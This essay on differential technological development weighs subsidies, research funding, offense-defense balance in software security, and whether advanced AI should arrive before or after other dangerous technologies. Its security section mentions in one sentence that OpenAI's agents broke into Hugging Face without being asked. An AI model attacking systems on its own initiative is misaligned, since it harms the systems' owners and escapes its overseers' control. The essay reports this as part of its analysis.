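The critic who debated Christiano knew of no case where a deliberate attempt to change the direction of progress had worked. Solar power is the best candidate for a counterexample. According to Drago, worry about the climate led governments and investors to put money and talent into renewable energy while it was uneconomic, and to keep supporting it until it could compete with fossil fuels.

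The mechanism is a learning curve. As AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains, the cost of a product normally falls with the total amount that people have ever made, following a power law, and solar and wind power have done this. If $Q$ is cumulative production and $Q_0$ its starting value, the cost is

$$C=C_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}.$$

Suppose each doubling of production cuts the cost by a fifth, which is close to the long-run figure for solar panels, and a panel must become ten times cheaper before it can compete. That takes a little over ten doublings. If few people buy panels at the early price and production doubles every four years, competitive panels arrive in about 41 years. If subsidies make production double every two years, they arrive in about 21. The subsidies bring the technology forward by about two decades, even though the laws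 of physics and the prerequisites are the same in both cases.

The doubling times are invented, and we can't observe how costs would have changed without subsidies. Some of the fall in cost may have come from research that would have happened anyway, and cheaper panels also raise sales, so we can't conclude from the curve alone that sales lowered the cost. Still, the subsidies plausibly caused much of the fall, since for years few customers would have paid the full price.

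A study of the car industry by the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues gives more direct evidence about invention. It compared firms' patents for clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, with their patents for combustion engines. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technologies and fewer dirty ones. Economists call this response of research to prices and policies "directed technical change". Firms sell in different countries and so face different fuel prices in the same year, which helps to separate the effect of prices from a general trend. The study also found that firms tend to continue in the direction they have already taken. An early push can therefore have a lasting effect, and delay makes it harder to change direction because more earlier work has to be overcome.

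Other products may have owed their success to similar pushes. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric refrigerators over gas ones to the electricity industry's influence on consumers. Maas notes that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, but lost it partly because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring.

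### What it costs to move a scientist

Unlike cheap solar panels, much protective research has no customers waiting for it, so anyone who wants more of it has to persuade scientists to change what they work on.

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, supports projects that scientists propose themselves and also requests proposals on topics it chooses. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) explains why a funder might want both. Scientists usually know best which ideas are promising, but they compete for prestige and for credit for being first, which may lead them away from what society needs.

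Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the requests for proposals to estimate how readily scientists change direction for money, and found that they do so reluctantly. According to an early version of the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract calls a move of that size a qualitatively small difference.

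Scientists' decisions to apply for a grant depended much more on its similarity to their earlier work than on its size. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. A funder who announces a new programme will therefore get applications mainly from scientists already doing similar work, some of whom would have done the funded work anyway.

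Myers also found that the scientists who pursue targeted grants appear to be more productive, which may more than cover the extra cost. So the funder may get good value for money while changing the direction of science only slightly. The high cost is for scientists who have already built a career in one field. Students who haven't yet specialised should be cheaper to attract, though Myers's estimates don't cover them.

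### Technologies that people held back

If nobody could resist a profitable technology, there should be few cases where people did. AI Impacts looked for such cases, and Jeffrey Heninger investigated three. The table gives the rough values from AI Impacts' list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
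| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements after accidents |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers with covid | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but earn no credit for speed |

These numbers measure the benefit to society, and it isn't clear that any company or country could have captured much of it. A vaccine maker that finished two months earlier might have sold few extra doses. AI Impacts thinks the real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

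Each of the three technologies would arguably have protected people from climate change, air pollution or a pandemic. The cases are evidence that societies can change the order in which technologies arrive, but the change may not be for the better.

Nuclear power also shows how a learning curve can reverse. Plants at first became cheaper as countries built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition made them more expensive, and AI Impacts says that safety oversight raised construction costs in the United States tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants and tried fewer designs, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply, and costs stayed high. Solar power became cheaper over the following decades as more of it was built, so policy helped to change which of the two became cheap first.

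*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) uses nuclear power to question Bostrom's premise that nobody can prevent a technology with large commercial potential. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, thinks that opposition stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of reactor, even without a ban, by making them too expensive to develop. He answers the objection that these reactors therefore had no commercial potential by arguing that public sentiment, among other things, can radically change a technology's commercial potential. He compares bans to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

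Sometimes one company's position makes delay easier. Nielsen cites ASML, a Dutch firm with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. It has restricted sales to China under American pressure. He thinks a rival could eventually match its machines, but that this might take well over a decade.

The determinist can answer that none of this applies to technologies that offer an overwhelming advantage. Drago calls this position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that any technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair when they judge the advantage afterwards, but people recognised the advantage of nuclear weapons in advance, and several states built them. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. This restraint kept the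 number of nuclear powers low but didn't prevent the bomb from being built.

Historians may miss other cases because a weapon that nobody built leaves few traces. Maas therefore thinks people underestimate how often restraint has worked. But his list includes nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains, and it is hard to know how many of the listed projects would have succeeded with more money.

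The claim about substitutes also supports the case for differential progress. If people easily give up a dangerous technology when something else does the same job, then inventing a substitute can make restraint possible. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, then working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, propose that governments use low-risk substitutes in this way. They cite preferential support for low-emission technology as a precedent, and conclude that changing the relative timing of technologies is sometimes feasible, even after a harmful one has spread.

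### From solar panels to existential risk

Fossil fuels came into wide use more than a century before cheap solar panels, so the protection arrived after the danger. Solar power could still do a lot of good because the damage from carbon dioxide accumulates gradually. A virus that kills most of humanity in its first year would leave no time for a late protection to help. The solar case supports the claim that money can speed up one technology relative to another, but it isn't an example of protection arriving first.

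Governments also spent heavily on solar power for decades, and they had a simple measure of success, the price of electricity. Fuel taxes influence firms that expect to sell cars. A donor who wants a defence against an unknown virus can't rely on such a simple measure or on firms that expect sales. The patent evidence is also limited because a patent is only a step towards a technology. A firm can file many more patents on clean engines without bringing the electric car forward by a year.

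A few years can still matter, because each year taken off a negative gap removes a year of exposure. A donor can therefore do some good without reversing the order.

How many years a small funder can buy depends mainly on the size of the field. Suppose that a field spends a steady amount each year and will reach its goal in $N$ years, and that its speed is proportional to spending raised to a power $\lambda$. If a funder increases spending by a fraction $f$, the time saved is

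$$N\left[1-(1+f)^{-\lambda}\right].$$

Suppose $N=20$ and $\lambda=1/2$, so that quadrupling the money doubles the speed. A funder who adds $2 million a year to a protective field that spends $20 million a year brings its goal forward by about eleven months. The same grant to a field that spends $20 billion a year brings its goal forward by about nine hours. Taking $2 million a year away from the larger field would delay its goal by about nine hours.

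These invented numbers probably overstate the funder's effect. On Myers's early estimate, $2 million a year would move only two established scientists a short distance, so $\lambda$ may be well below one half unless the money goes to people already in the field or to newcomers. The gain also shrinks if other donors respond by giving less. If their cuts offset half of the grant, the gain falls from eleven months to about six. Small funders can realistically aim to gain months in a field that few others support, but they can't afford to delay a rich industry.

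Influential members of a small scientific community may achieve more than money can. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts concludes that scientists have particularly strong influence when a technology is young. It doubts that a taboo would work as well on AI, where many people have already invested their careers and a regulator may struggle to tell a data centre training a powerful model from one updating a search engine.

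## Can protective technologies be told apart from dangerous ones?

A donor who can speed up one technology still has to choose the right one, because speeding up a dangerous technology by mistake worsens the order in which technologies arrive.

### Making a danger safer, blocking it or replacing it

In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues named three kinds of technology that can reduce a specific risk. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, such as a containment building added to a nuclear reactor. A defensive technology protects people from the danger without changing it, as a vaccine does. A substitute gives people the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

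Each kind of protective technology needs different people to cooperate. A reactor's owner has to build the containment, and a careless owner may leave it out. Customers have to want the substitute. But people can get vaccinated against a virus without any help from whoever made it. Defence is therefore the natural choice against attackers, who won't fit a safety device or settle for a harmless alternative. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, quotes a related warning that delaying a technology or making it safer may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead its development.

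Safety technologies and substitutes can also backfire. Suppose a new design halves the chance of an accident at each reactor, but reassures people so much that countries build three times as many. The expected number of accidents then rises by half. Similarly, research meant to make AI safe can end up making it more capable. Nielsen's example of a substitute is refrigerator makers' switch from poisonous ammonia to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which he counts as an incomplete success for the market. CFCs were much safer to have in a kitchen, but turned out to destroy the ozone layer.

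Sandbrink and colleagues think their approach can work under two conditions. People must be able to anticipate a technology's effects, or at least identify them once they appear, and they must be able to change when it arrives relative to others. The researchers find that both are sometimes possible. They offer the approach as a way to generate options, which officials should then weigh against their other priorities. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), keeps both conditions and renames the approach.

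It is easier to tell whether a technology reduces a specific risk than whether it is good overall. CFCs did reduce the risk of poisoning from refrigerants, but they also damaged the ozone layer. A longtermist who wants to lower the total risk to humanity has to add up all of a technology's effects, including those nobody was looking for.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed his own version in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), which reviews the year after that essay, he applies two tests to a technology. It should make protecting people easier relative to harming them, and it should do so without giving a central authority more power. A surveillance system that caught every would-be terrorist might pass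 the first test, but it would fail the second.

The technologies Buterin favours protect people against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation. They include open-source vaccines, air filters, wastewater monitoring and methods for proving mathematically that software does what it should. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and Community Notes, which lets social network users attach corrections to misleading posts.

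He imagines a new virus appearing in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect it almost as soon as scientists have sequenced it, and filters already remove much of it from indoor air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If the 60 per cent who follow the advice each pass on 60 per cent fewer infections, the average falls by another 36 per cent, to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. No single measure has to work perfectly, and the filters help even against a virus that nobody expected.

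Buterin has two reasons for wanting power to stay dispersed. He thinks that where attack is easy, people end up either in constant danger or under a protector who never gives up control. He also thinks central authorities are often a source of risk. Governments funded research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and he suspects this may have caused the covid pandemic, though its origin is still in dispute. He blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that covid spreads through the air.

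Buterin's two tests can conflict. He hopes that any modern medical facility will be able to make a new vaccine from published instructions, without waiting for a large company. But many more people would then have biological equipment and skills, some of which might also be useful for making a virus. Licensing the equipment could reduce this risk, but only by giving some authority more control. Buterin lists the growing accessibility of biotechnology as a reason for hope and doesn't discuss how it could help attackers.

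Unlike people who want to slow dangerous fields, he would start by building defences. He shares the common worries that delay would do harm and that rivals would secretly keep going. He accepts that restraint has worked in some cases, such as limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

The objection to his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, the defences won't be ready, so someone has to slow the dangerous technology too. His preferred answer is legal liability for harm, possibly extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks to cause a catastrophe. Everyone would then have a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

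If Buterin were convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, which would make it hard to exempt the military. Buterin calls both liability and the computing cut stopgaps, because he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

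### Research that serves both sides

Vaccines are a standard example of a protective technology, but vaccine research is dual use. To make a vaccine that keeps working, scientists study which parts of a virus the immune system recognises and how the virus could change to escape it. Someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine could use the same findings. A project's purpose isn't a reliable guide to its risks either, since the researchers who made the lethal mousepox strain were trying to stop mice from breeding.

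Timing makes this worse, because a scientific paper reaches everyone at once, while a vaccine based on it still has to go through trials and manufacturing. Suppose the paper lets attackers build a more dangerous virus in two years, but the vaccine takes five. Research intended to protect people would then leave them without a vaccine for three years after attackers could build the virus. Even if the finished vaccine is protective, speeding up the early research without also speeding up trials and manufacturing could do harm.

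Products that don't depend on knowledge of a particular virus are easier to classify. An air filter removes viruses that nobody has studied, and making the filter doesn't teach anyone how to build a virus.

Even a finished vaccine can help an attacker. Nielsen points out that a country could withhold it from its enemies, and that invaders are said to have deliberately infected native populations with smallpox while being immune themselves. A government planning biological warfare might therefore want a vaccine first. But a group that wanted to kill everyone would gain nothing from one, so whether a vaccine counts as protective depends partly on which attackers people fear. Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective on balance.

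Better tools may not help defenders if causing harm is easier than preventing it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts the behaviour of proteins. Even a very capable model may struggle to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. If so, giving everyone better models of this kind would favour attackers, even if defenders always had the best ones.

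Some people hope to solve the problem through design. *Beyond Defensive Technology* examines whether a technology could be made to work only when someone is using it for defence. One attempt would be a program that searches for flaws only in software its user can prove they own. It would protect people only as long as attackers lacked an equally good unrestricted program.

### When more effort changes who benefits

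The same technology can also favour attackers at one time and defenders at another. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict put in more effort. In one of their models, both sides search for flaws in software, and the attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. Such a flaw is known as a zero-day.

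Let the software have $N$ flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find $A$ of them and the defender enough to find $D$, and neither can find more than $N$. If they search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

$$E[S]=A\times\frac{N-D}{N}.$$

The attacker finds $A$ flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction $(N-D)/N$ of them. With ten flaws and equal effort $x$, the expected number of zero-days is $x(10-x)/10$. The table also shows the chance that the attacker has at least one, which is $1-1/\binom{10}{x}$ if each side finds exactly $x$ flaws.

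| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

If an attacker and a defender each find the same number of the ten flaws in a piece of software, extra effort by both helps the attacker at first, because when each finds only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones. Once each side finds more than half, extra effort helps the defender, who leaves fewer flaws for the attacker to exploit. A tool that doubles what both sides find from two flaws to four raises the expected number of zero-days (flaws that only the attacker has found) from 1.6 to 2.4. Doubling what both sides find from five to ten reduces it from 2.5 to zero.

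The right-hand column is less encouraging because, if a single zero-day is enough for a successful attack, a defender who finds nine of ten flaws is no safer than one who finds only one, as long as the attacker keeps up. The defender is safe only after finding all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognise that an attack's success can reasonably be measured in several ways, and here the choice of measure largely determines how much extra searching is worth. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that defining a single balance between attack and defence is probably not feasible, and recommends pushing towards defence wherever the balance lies. That is sensible, but a funder still has to know whether a particular tool favours attack or defence.

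Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When armies are small, an attacker can concentrate troops at a weak point and break through. If both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually hold the whole front. They cite the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany went around them, and cost was apparently a significant reason France hadn't extended them. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defender might have done better.

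This pattern appears if a fully defended point is nearly safe, the defender has the resources to cover every point, and the attacker can exploit gaps until that happens. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, and each missile that gets through has a 50 per cent chance of hitting a ship, then ten missiles against ten interceptors score one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred score ten. Extra interceptors can't form a wall around the ship because they would get in each other's way. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

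Garfinkel and Dafoe left the analysis of pathogen attacks for future work, but their conditions suggest why air filters and vaccines may differ as defenses. A country could eventually put filters in most of its buildings, much as an army can cover a whole front, but it cannot stockpile a vaccine against every virus someone might design.

### Nielsen's doubts

Nielsen thinks the ambiguity extends well beyond biology and computing. He has heard some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive and others call the same technology obviously offensive. One of his examples is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which could destroy another country but is meant to deter attacks. Critics of President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan argued that even a missile shield, which looks purely defensive, would make the United States less afraid of retaliation and so more likely to strike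 first.

Buterin wants to speed up brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a computer, because they could help people keep pace with AI. Nielsen sees that possibility too, but warns that companies and governments could use the devices to influence or even dominate people. He thinks whether they are protective or dangerous depends on who owns them, how secure they are and whether open versions exist, and designers have yet to settle most of those questions. Geoengineering could limit the damage from climate change, but it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon. In 2019, Bostrom warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals change the climate on their own.

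Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance, because it could help enforce necessary rules, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He also suspects that people classify technologies according to whichever danger is getting attention. Around 2002, many people worried about nanotechnology, while today more worry about AI, and their views about which research is protective have changed too.

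These examples lead Nielsen to doubt whether differential technological development is a useful category for new technologies. He thinks existing technologies are often reasonably easy to classify, and gives fire-resistant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear cases. But fire-resistant building materials aren't an entirely clear case, because asbestos was a popular one, and breathing its fibres causes cancer, often decades later. Nielsen lists asbestos elsewhere among products introduced as miracles with little oversight.

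Aircraft safety is a better example. After the crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly, so companies had a strong reason to fix it. Nielsen calls this process a safety loop. It works poorly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people, as it was with asbestos and CFCs.

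Engineers learn from crashes whether a safety measure works. People trying to reduce existential risk cannot learn this way, because human extinction could happen only once, so they have to rely more on models, forecasts, and smaller disasters that may or may not resemble the large one.

Nielsen wants people with different backgrounds to assess each line of work independently, and to repeat the assessment regularly. He also suggests historical studies of which technologies had surprising effects. These steps would make classification more reliable, though independent assessors can share the same blind spots.

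### Computer security in 2026

AI models that find flaws in software are hard to classify as protective or dangerous, because the same model can help a company repair a flaw or help a criminal use it to break in. Such a model may also attack without anyone asking it to, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives two conflicting predictions for the short term. If each side still finds only a small share of the flaws, better tools help attackers. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. If both find exactly the same flaws and the defender repairs each one immediately, the attacker gets no zero-days, however hard it searches. In the long run, defenders win if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones. But AI also writes software, which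 may increase the number of new flaws.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds a complication. Let $q$ be a measure of insecurity, $a$ the attacker's investment in AI and $d$ the defender's. Its central quantity is the ratio

$$R=\frac{\partial q/\partial a}{-\partial q/\partial d}.$$

When $R$ is below 1, another unit of AI helps the defender more than the attacker. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and can also make the defender's AI less effective. This second effect adds to $R$ in proportion to $d$. For example, if another unit of attacking AI makes defensive AI 2 per cent less effective, it adds 0.2 to $R$ when the defender has invested ten units and 0.8 when the defender has invested forty. So heavy investment in defence doesn't guarantee that further progress will favour the defender.

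The answer also differs between organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's findings to AI and contrasts firms willing to pay for the best security with organisations that lag behind. A large bank might find most of its security flaws while a small hospital finds almost none, so a new tool could make the bank safer and the hospital less safe.

Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery and repair as separate investments. While attacks continue, the benefit of a little more discovery is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m\mu}$, where $m$ is the rate of discovery and $\mu$ the rate of repair. Quadrupling the rate of discovery therefore halves the value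 of further discovery, but by the paper's formulas it reduces the value of faster repair by at most a third. As AI makes flaws cheaper to find, defenders may gain more by spending their next dollar on repair.

AI companies can try to make a dual-use model protective by controlling who gets it first. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, is meant to give defenders earlier access. This approach can allow protective uses to start before harmful ones, even though nobody can separate the technology itself into safe and dangerous parts.

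A head start helps defenders more when they can repair flaws quickly. Suppose a model finds eight flaws in a widely used program, and attackers get an equally good model three months after defenders do. An organisation that repairs half of its remaining flaws each month will have one left by then. An organisation that takes six months to repair half will still have five or six. A more powerful model can make the problem worse. If it finds eighty flaws and maintainers can repair only ten a month, fifty will remain when attackers catch up.

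Judging an early-access programme requires knowing how many flaws defenders found, how many they repaired on machines in use, and how many attackers exploited. The number found is the easiest for a company to publish but is the weakest evidence, since discoveries and successful attacks can rise together. A fair test would also compare organisations that had early access with similar ones that didn't. Otherwise, the programme might get credit for the safety of well-run companies that would have been safer anyway.

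The head start also depends on defenders having better models than attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that this advantage may largely disappear as models approach the best possible performance. If every capable model finds the same flaws, nobody gains from having a slightly better one, and the outcome depends on whether the task favours attack or defence. Early access is therefore most useful if defenders can repair most existing flaws before attackers catch up and can check new software before releasing it.

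### How sure a funder has to be

A funder doesn't have to be certain that a technology is protective. Let $q$ be the chance that it is, $B$ the benefit of speeding it up if so, and $H$ the harm if not. The work is worth funding when $qB>(1-q)H$, or

$$q>\frac{H}{B+H}.$$

A funder needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that a technology is protective if its possible harm is as large as its benefit, about 9 per cent sure if the harm is a tenth of the benefit, and about 91 per cent sure if the harm is ten times the benefit. Air filters are a good choice even for someone who doubts that they will stop the next pandemic, because the worst likely result is wasted money. A general method for designing viruses could help vaccine makers, but it could do so much harm that a funder would need very strong evidence that it helps them more than attackers.

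These thresholds favour specific applications over whole fields. Biotechnology includes both testing filters and designing viruses, so a general biotechnology grant may speed up both and leave the gap between them unchanged. Similarly, nobody can say whether models that find software flaws are protective in general, but a grant that pays engineers to find and repair flaws in hospital software before criminals find them is fairly easy to classify.

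Predictions also get less reliable over longer periods. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a new invention or change in use will make a protective technology harmful. The chance that it stays protective is then 86 per cent over three years, but only 21 per cent over thirty. The 5 per cent is invented, and the real figure may be close to zero for air filters. It could be much higher for a new kind of brain implant, so a funder might pay for one or two years of work at a time and ask outside reviewers to classify the technology again before each renewal.

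## Should advanced AI come before or after other dangerous technologies?

A superintelligent machine could cause an existential catastrophe, but a safe one could protect people from engineered viruses, nanotechnology and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Several writers have calculated whether people should want it early or late, and they disagree mainly because they use different estimates of the risks.

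### One dangerous transition or several

In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and pandemics. It could also help with the much larger risks from new technologies. If people develop advanced nanotechnology first and superintelligence later, they have to survive both transitions. If superintelligence comes first and is safe, it can help them survive the transition to nanotechnology. But the earlier superintelligence comes, the less time people have to learn how to control it.

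Suppose superintelligence carries a risk $a$ if it comes first and a smaller risk $a'$ if people have longer to prepare. Let $b$ be the combined risk from the other technologies, and suppose that a safe superintelligence would remove all of it. The total risk is then $a$ if superintelligence comes first and $b+(1-b)a'$ if it comes last. Putting it last is safer only if

$$a'<\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

If $a$ is 10 per cent and $b$ is 8 per cent, the extra preparation has to cut the risk from superintelligence to about 2 per cent. If $b$ is also 10 per cent, no amount of preparation is enough. But if superintelligence still arrives first after a delay, the delay doesn't expose people to the other technologies, so it can be worthwhile even if it reduces $a$ only slightly.

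### Copying the human brain first

Bostrom also asked whether AI should come after whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists three possible advantages of developing emulation first. People know roughly how human minds perform, an emulation might inherit human values, and the transition might be slower.

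Bostrom had doubts about all three. Nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave. A copy good enough to do useful work might not be accurate enough to preserve a person's values, and even an accurate copy could be unkind, as people often are. A slower transition might be easier to control, but it also makes several rival powers more likely to emerge.

Research on emulation could also produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying a person. Even if emulation succeeds, a second transition, from emulations to AI, may follow. Bostrom thought this transition might be easier than going straight to AI, since fast and numerous emulations would be closer in ability to the AI they had to control.

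Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 10 per cent risk, while emulation carries 3 per cent and the later transition to AI another 5 per cent. Emulation first then carries a total risk of about 8 per cent. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that emulation research leads to neuromorphic AI instead, with a 15 per cent risk, the total rises to about 10 per cent, the same as going straight to AI. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its overall effect was unclear.

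He thought promoting emulation made more sense if it and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, which now looks improbable. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls emulating a human brain within our lifetime "a monumental task" and says only a few hundred researchers are working on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to match human research ability within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. Extra funding for emulation is therefore unlikely to make it arrive before AI, but might still help AI developers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations would give these developers dangerous capabilities before anyone had built a complete one.

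### Beckstead's calculation

Nick Beckstead compared the two sides of Bostrom's trade-off in *Differential technological development*, a 2015 post on GiveWell's blog. His figures came from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant gave humanity a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead guessed that the participants were unusually worried about such risks.

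He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 points a year. He also assumed that safe advanced AI would make these other risks negligible. Bringing AI forward by a year then removes 0.16 points of other risk, but leaves one year less to prepare for AI. This lowers the total unless the risk from AI rises by more than $0.1647/5$, or 3.29 per cent of its original value. (That would take it from 5 per cent to about 5.16 per cent.)

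In general, let $A$ be the risk from AI, $O$ the risk from everything else, and $N$ the number of years over which $O$ is spread. Bringing AI forward by $X$ years pays if

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A}<\frac{X}{N}\cdot\frac{O}{A}.$$

Beckstead worked out this limit for the survey and for several other ratios of AI risk to all other risks, which head the columns here:

| AI arrives | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 0.36 (the 2008 survey) | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
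|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year sooner | 11.76% | 3.92% | 3.29% | 1.18% | 0.39% | 0.12% |
| 5 years sooner | 58.82% | 19.61% | 16.47% | 5.88% | 1.96% | 0.59% |
| 10 years sooner | 117.65% | 39.22% | 32.94% | 11.76% | 3.92% | 1.18% |

Each percentage is the most the speed-up can raise AI risk, relative to its original level, without raising total risk.

The table doesn't show how much speeding up AI would raise the risk from it, and Beckstead couldn't think of a simple way to model this. As an illustration, he supposed that 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Each year of research would then reduce that risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points. Since each year without advanced AI adds 0.16 points of risk, speeding up AI would lower the overall risk by about 0.04 points for each year sooner it arrived.

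That margin is too small to support a policy. If safe AI removed only three-quarters of the other risks, speeding it up by a year would avoid less than 0.125 points of risk, and delay would be safer. Beckstead warned that AI might not remove them all, since nuclear weapons could remain very destructive. The result also depends on how research reduces AI risk. If it removes the same *proportion* of the remaining risk each year, halving it in 20 years, then losing a year raises AI risk by 3.5 per cent, which is also just over the limit. Beckstead concluded only that the effect of faster AI on total risk was unclear.

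### Ord's estimates reverse the answer

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 over a century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists Ord's estimates for the other dangers: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Ord's estimates are 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks together.

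If the risks are independent, the combined risk from everything except AI is about 8.7 per cent, or 0.087 percentage points a year over a hundred years. If 20 years of research halve the risk from AI, each year of research reduces it by an average of 0.25 percentage points. The reduction in risk from delaying AI by a year is now almost three times the risk added by waiting.

Ord's figures differ from the survey's in two ways, either of which would reverse the answer. Raising only the AI risk, from 5 to 10 per cent, doubles the risk that a year's research removes to 0.25 percentage points, which is more than the 0.16 points that a year's delay adds under the survey's figures. Lowering only the other risks to Ord's level reduces the risk added by a year's delay to 0.087 points, which is less than the 0.125 points that a year's research removes in Beckstead's example. If halving the AI risk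 takes 20 years and the other risks are spread over 85 years, developing AI sooner is safer only if the AI risk is less than about 47 per cent of all other risks combined. That ratio is 36 per cent in the survey and 115 per cent in Ord's figures.

Ord's figures include catastrophes that people survive, while the survey asked only about extinction. His 10 per cent already accounts for the serious effort he expects people to make on AI safety, so it isn't clear that another 20 years would halve it. The survey's 5 per cent has a similar problem. Beckstead pointed out that the participants must have made assumptions about when AI would arrive and how well people would have prepared, but nobody knows what those assumptions were.

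In a reply to Beckstead, Brian Tomasik estimated that the risk from AI was close to 10 times all other risks combined, and concluded that speeding up AI was still inadvisable under the model. At that ratio, speeding up AI by a year is worthwhile only if it raises the risk from AI by no more than 0.12 per cent of its value. If research would halve that risk in 20 years, losing a year of it would raise the risk by 2.5 per cent. The speed-up would be worthwhile only if the research needed more than 425 years to halve the risk.

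More recent opinion is closer to Ord than to the 2008 conference. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 10 per cent figure covers more than extinction, so it can't simply replace the 5 per cent, but it makes the low estimate for AI harder to defend.

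### How long to wait

McAleese put the risk from building superintelligence immediately at 50 per cent in 2022, because researchers had done so little work on making AI safe. If they needed about 50 years to solve the problem, each year would reduce the risk by about one percentage point. He called these numbers very uncertain, but thought they only had to be roughly right because the risks he was comparing differ so much.

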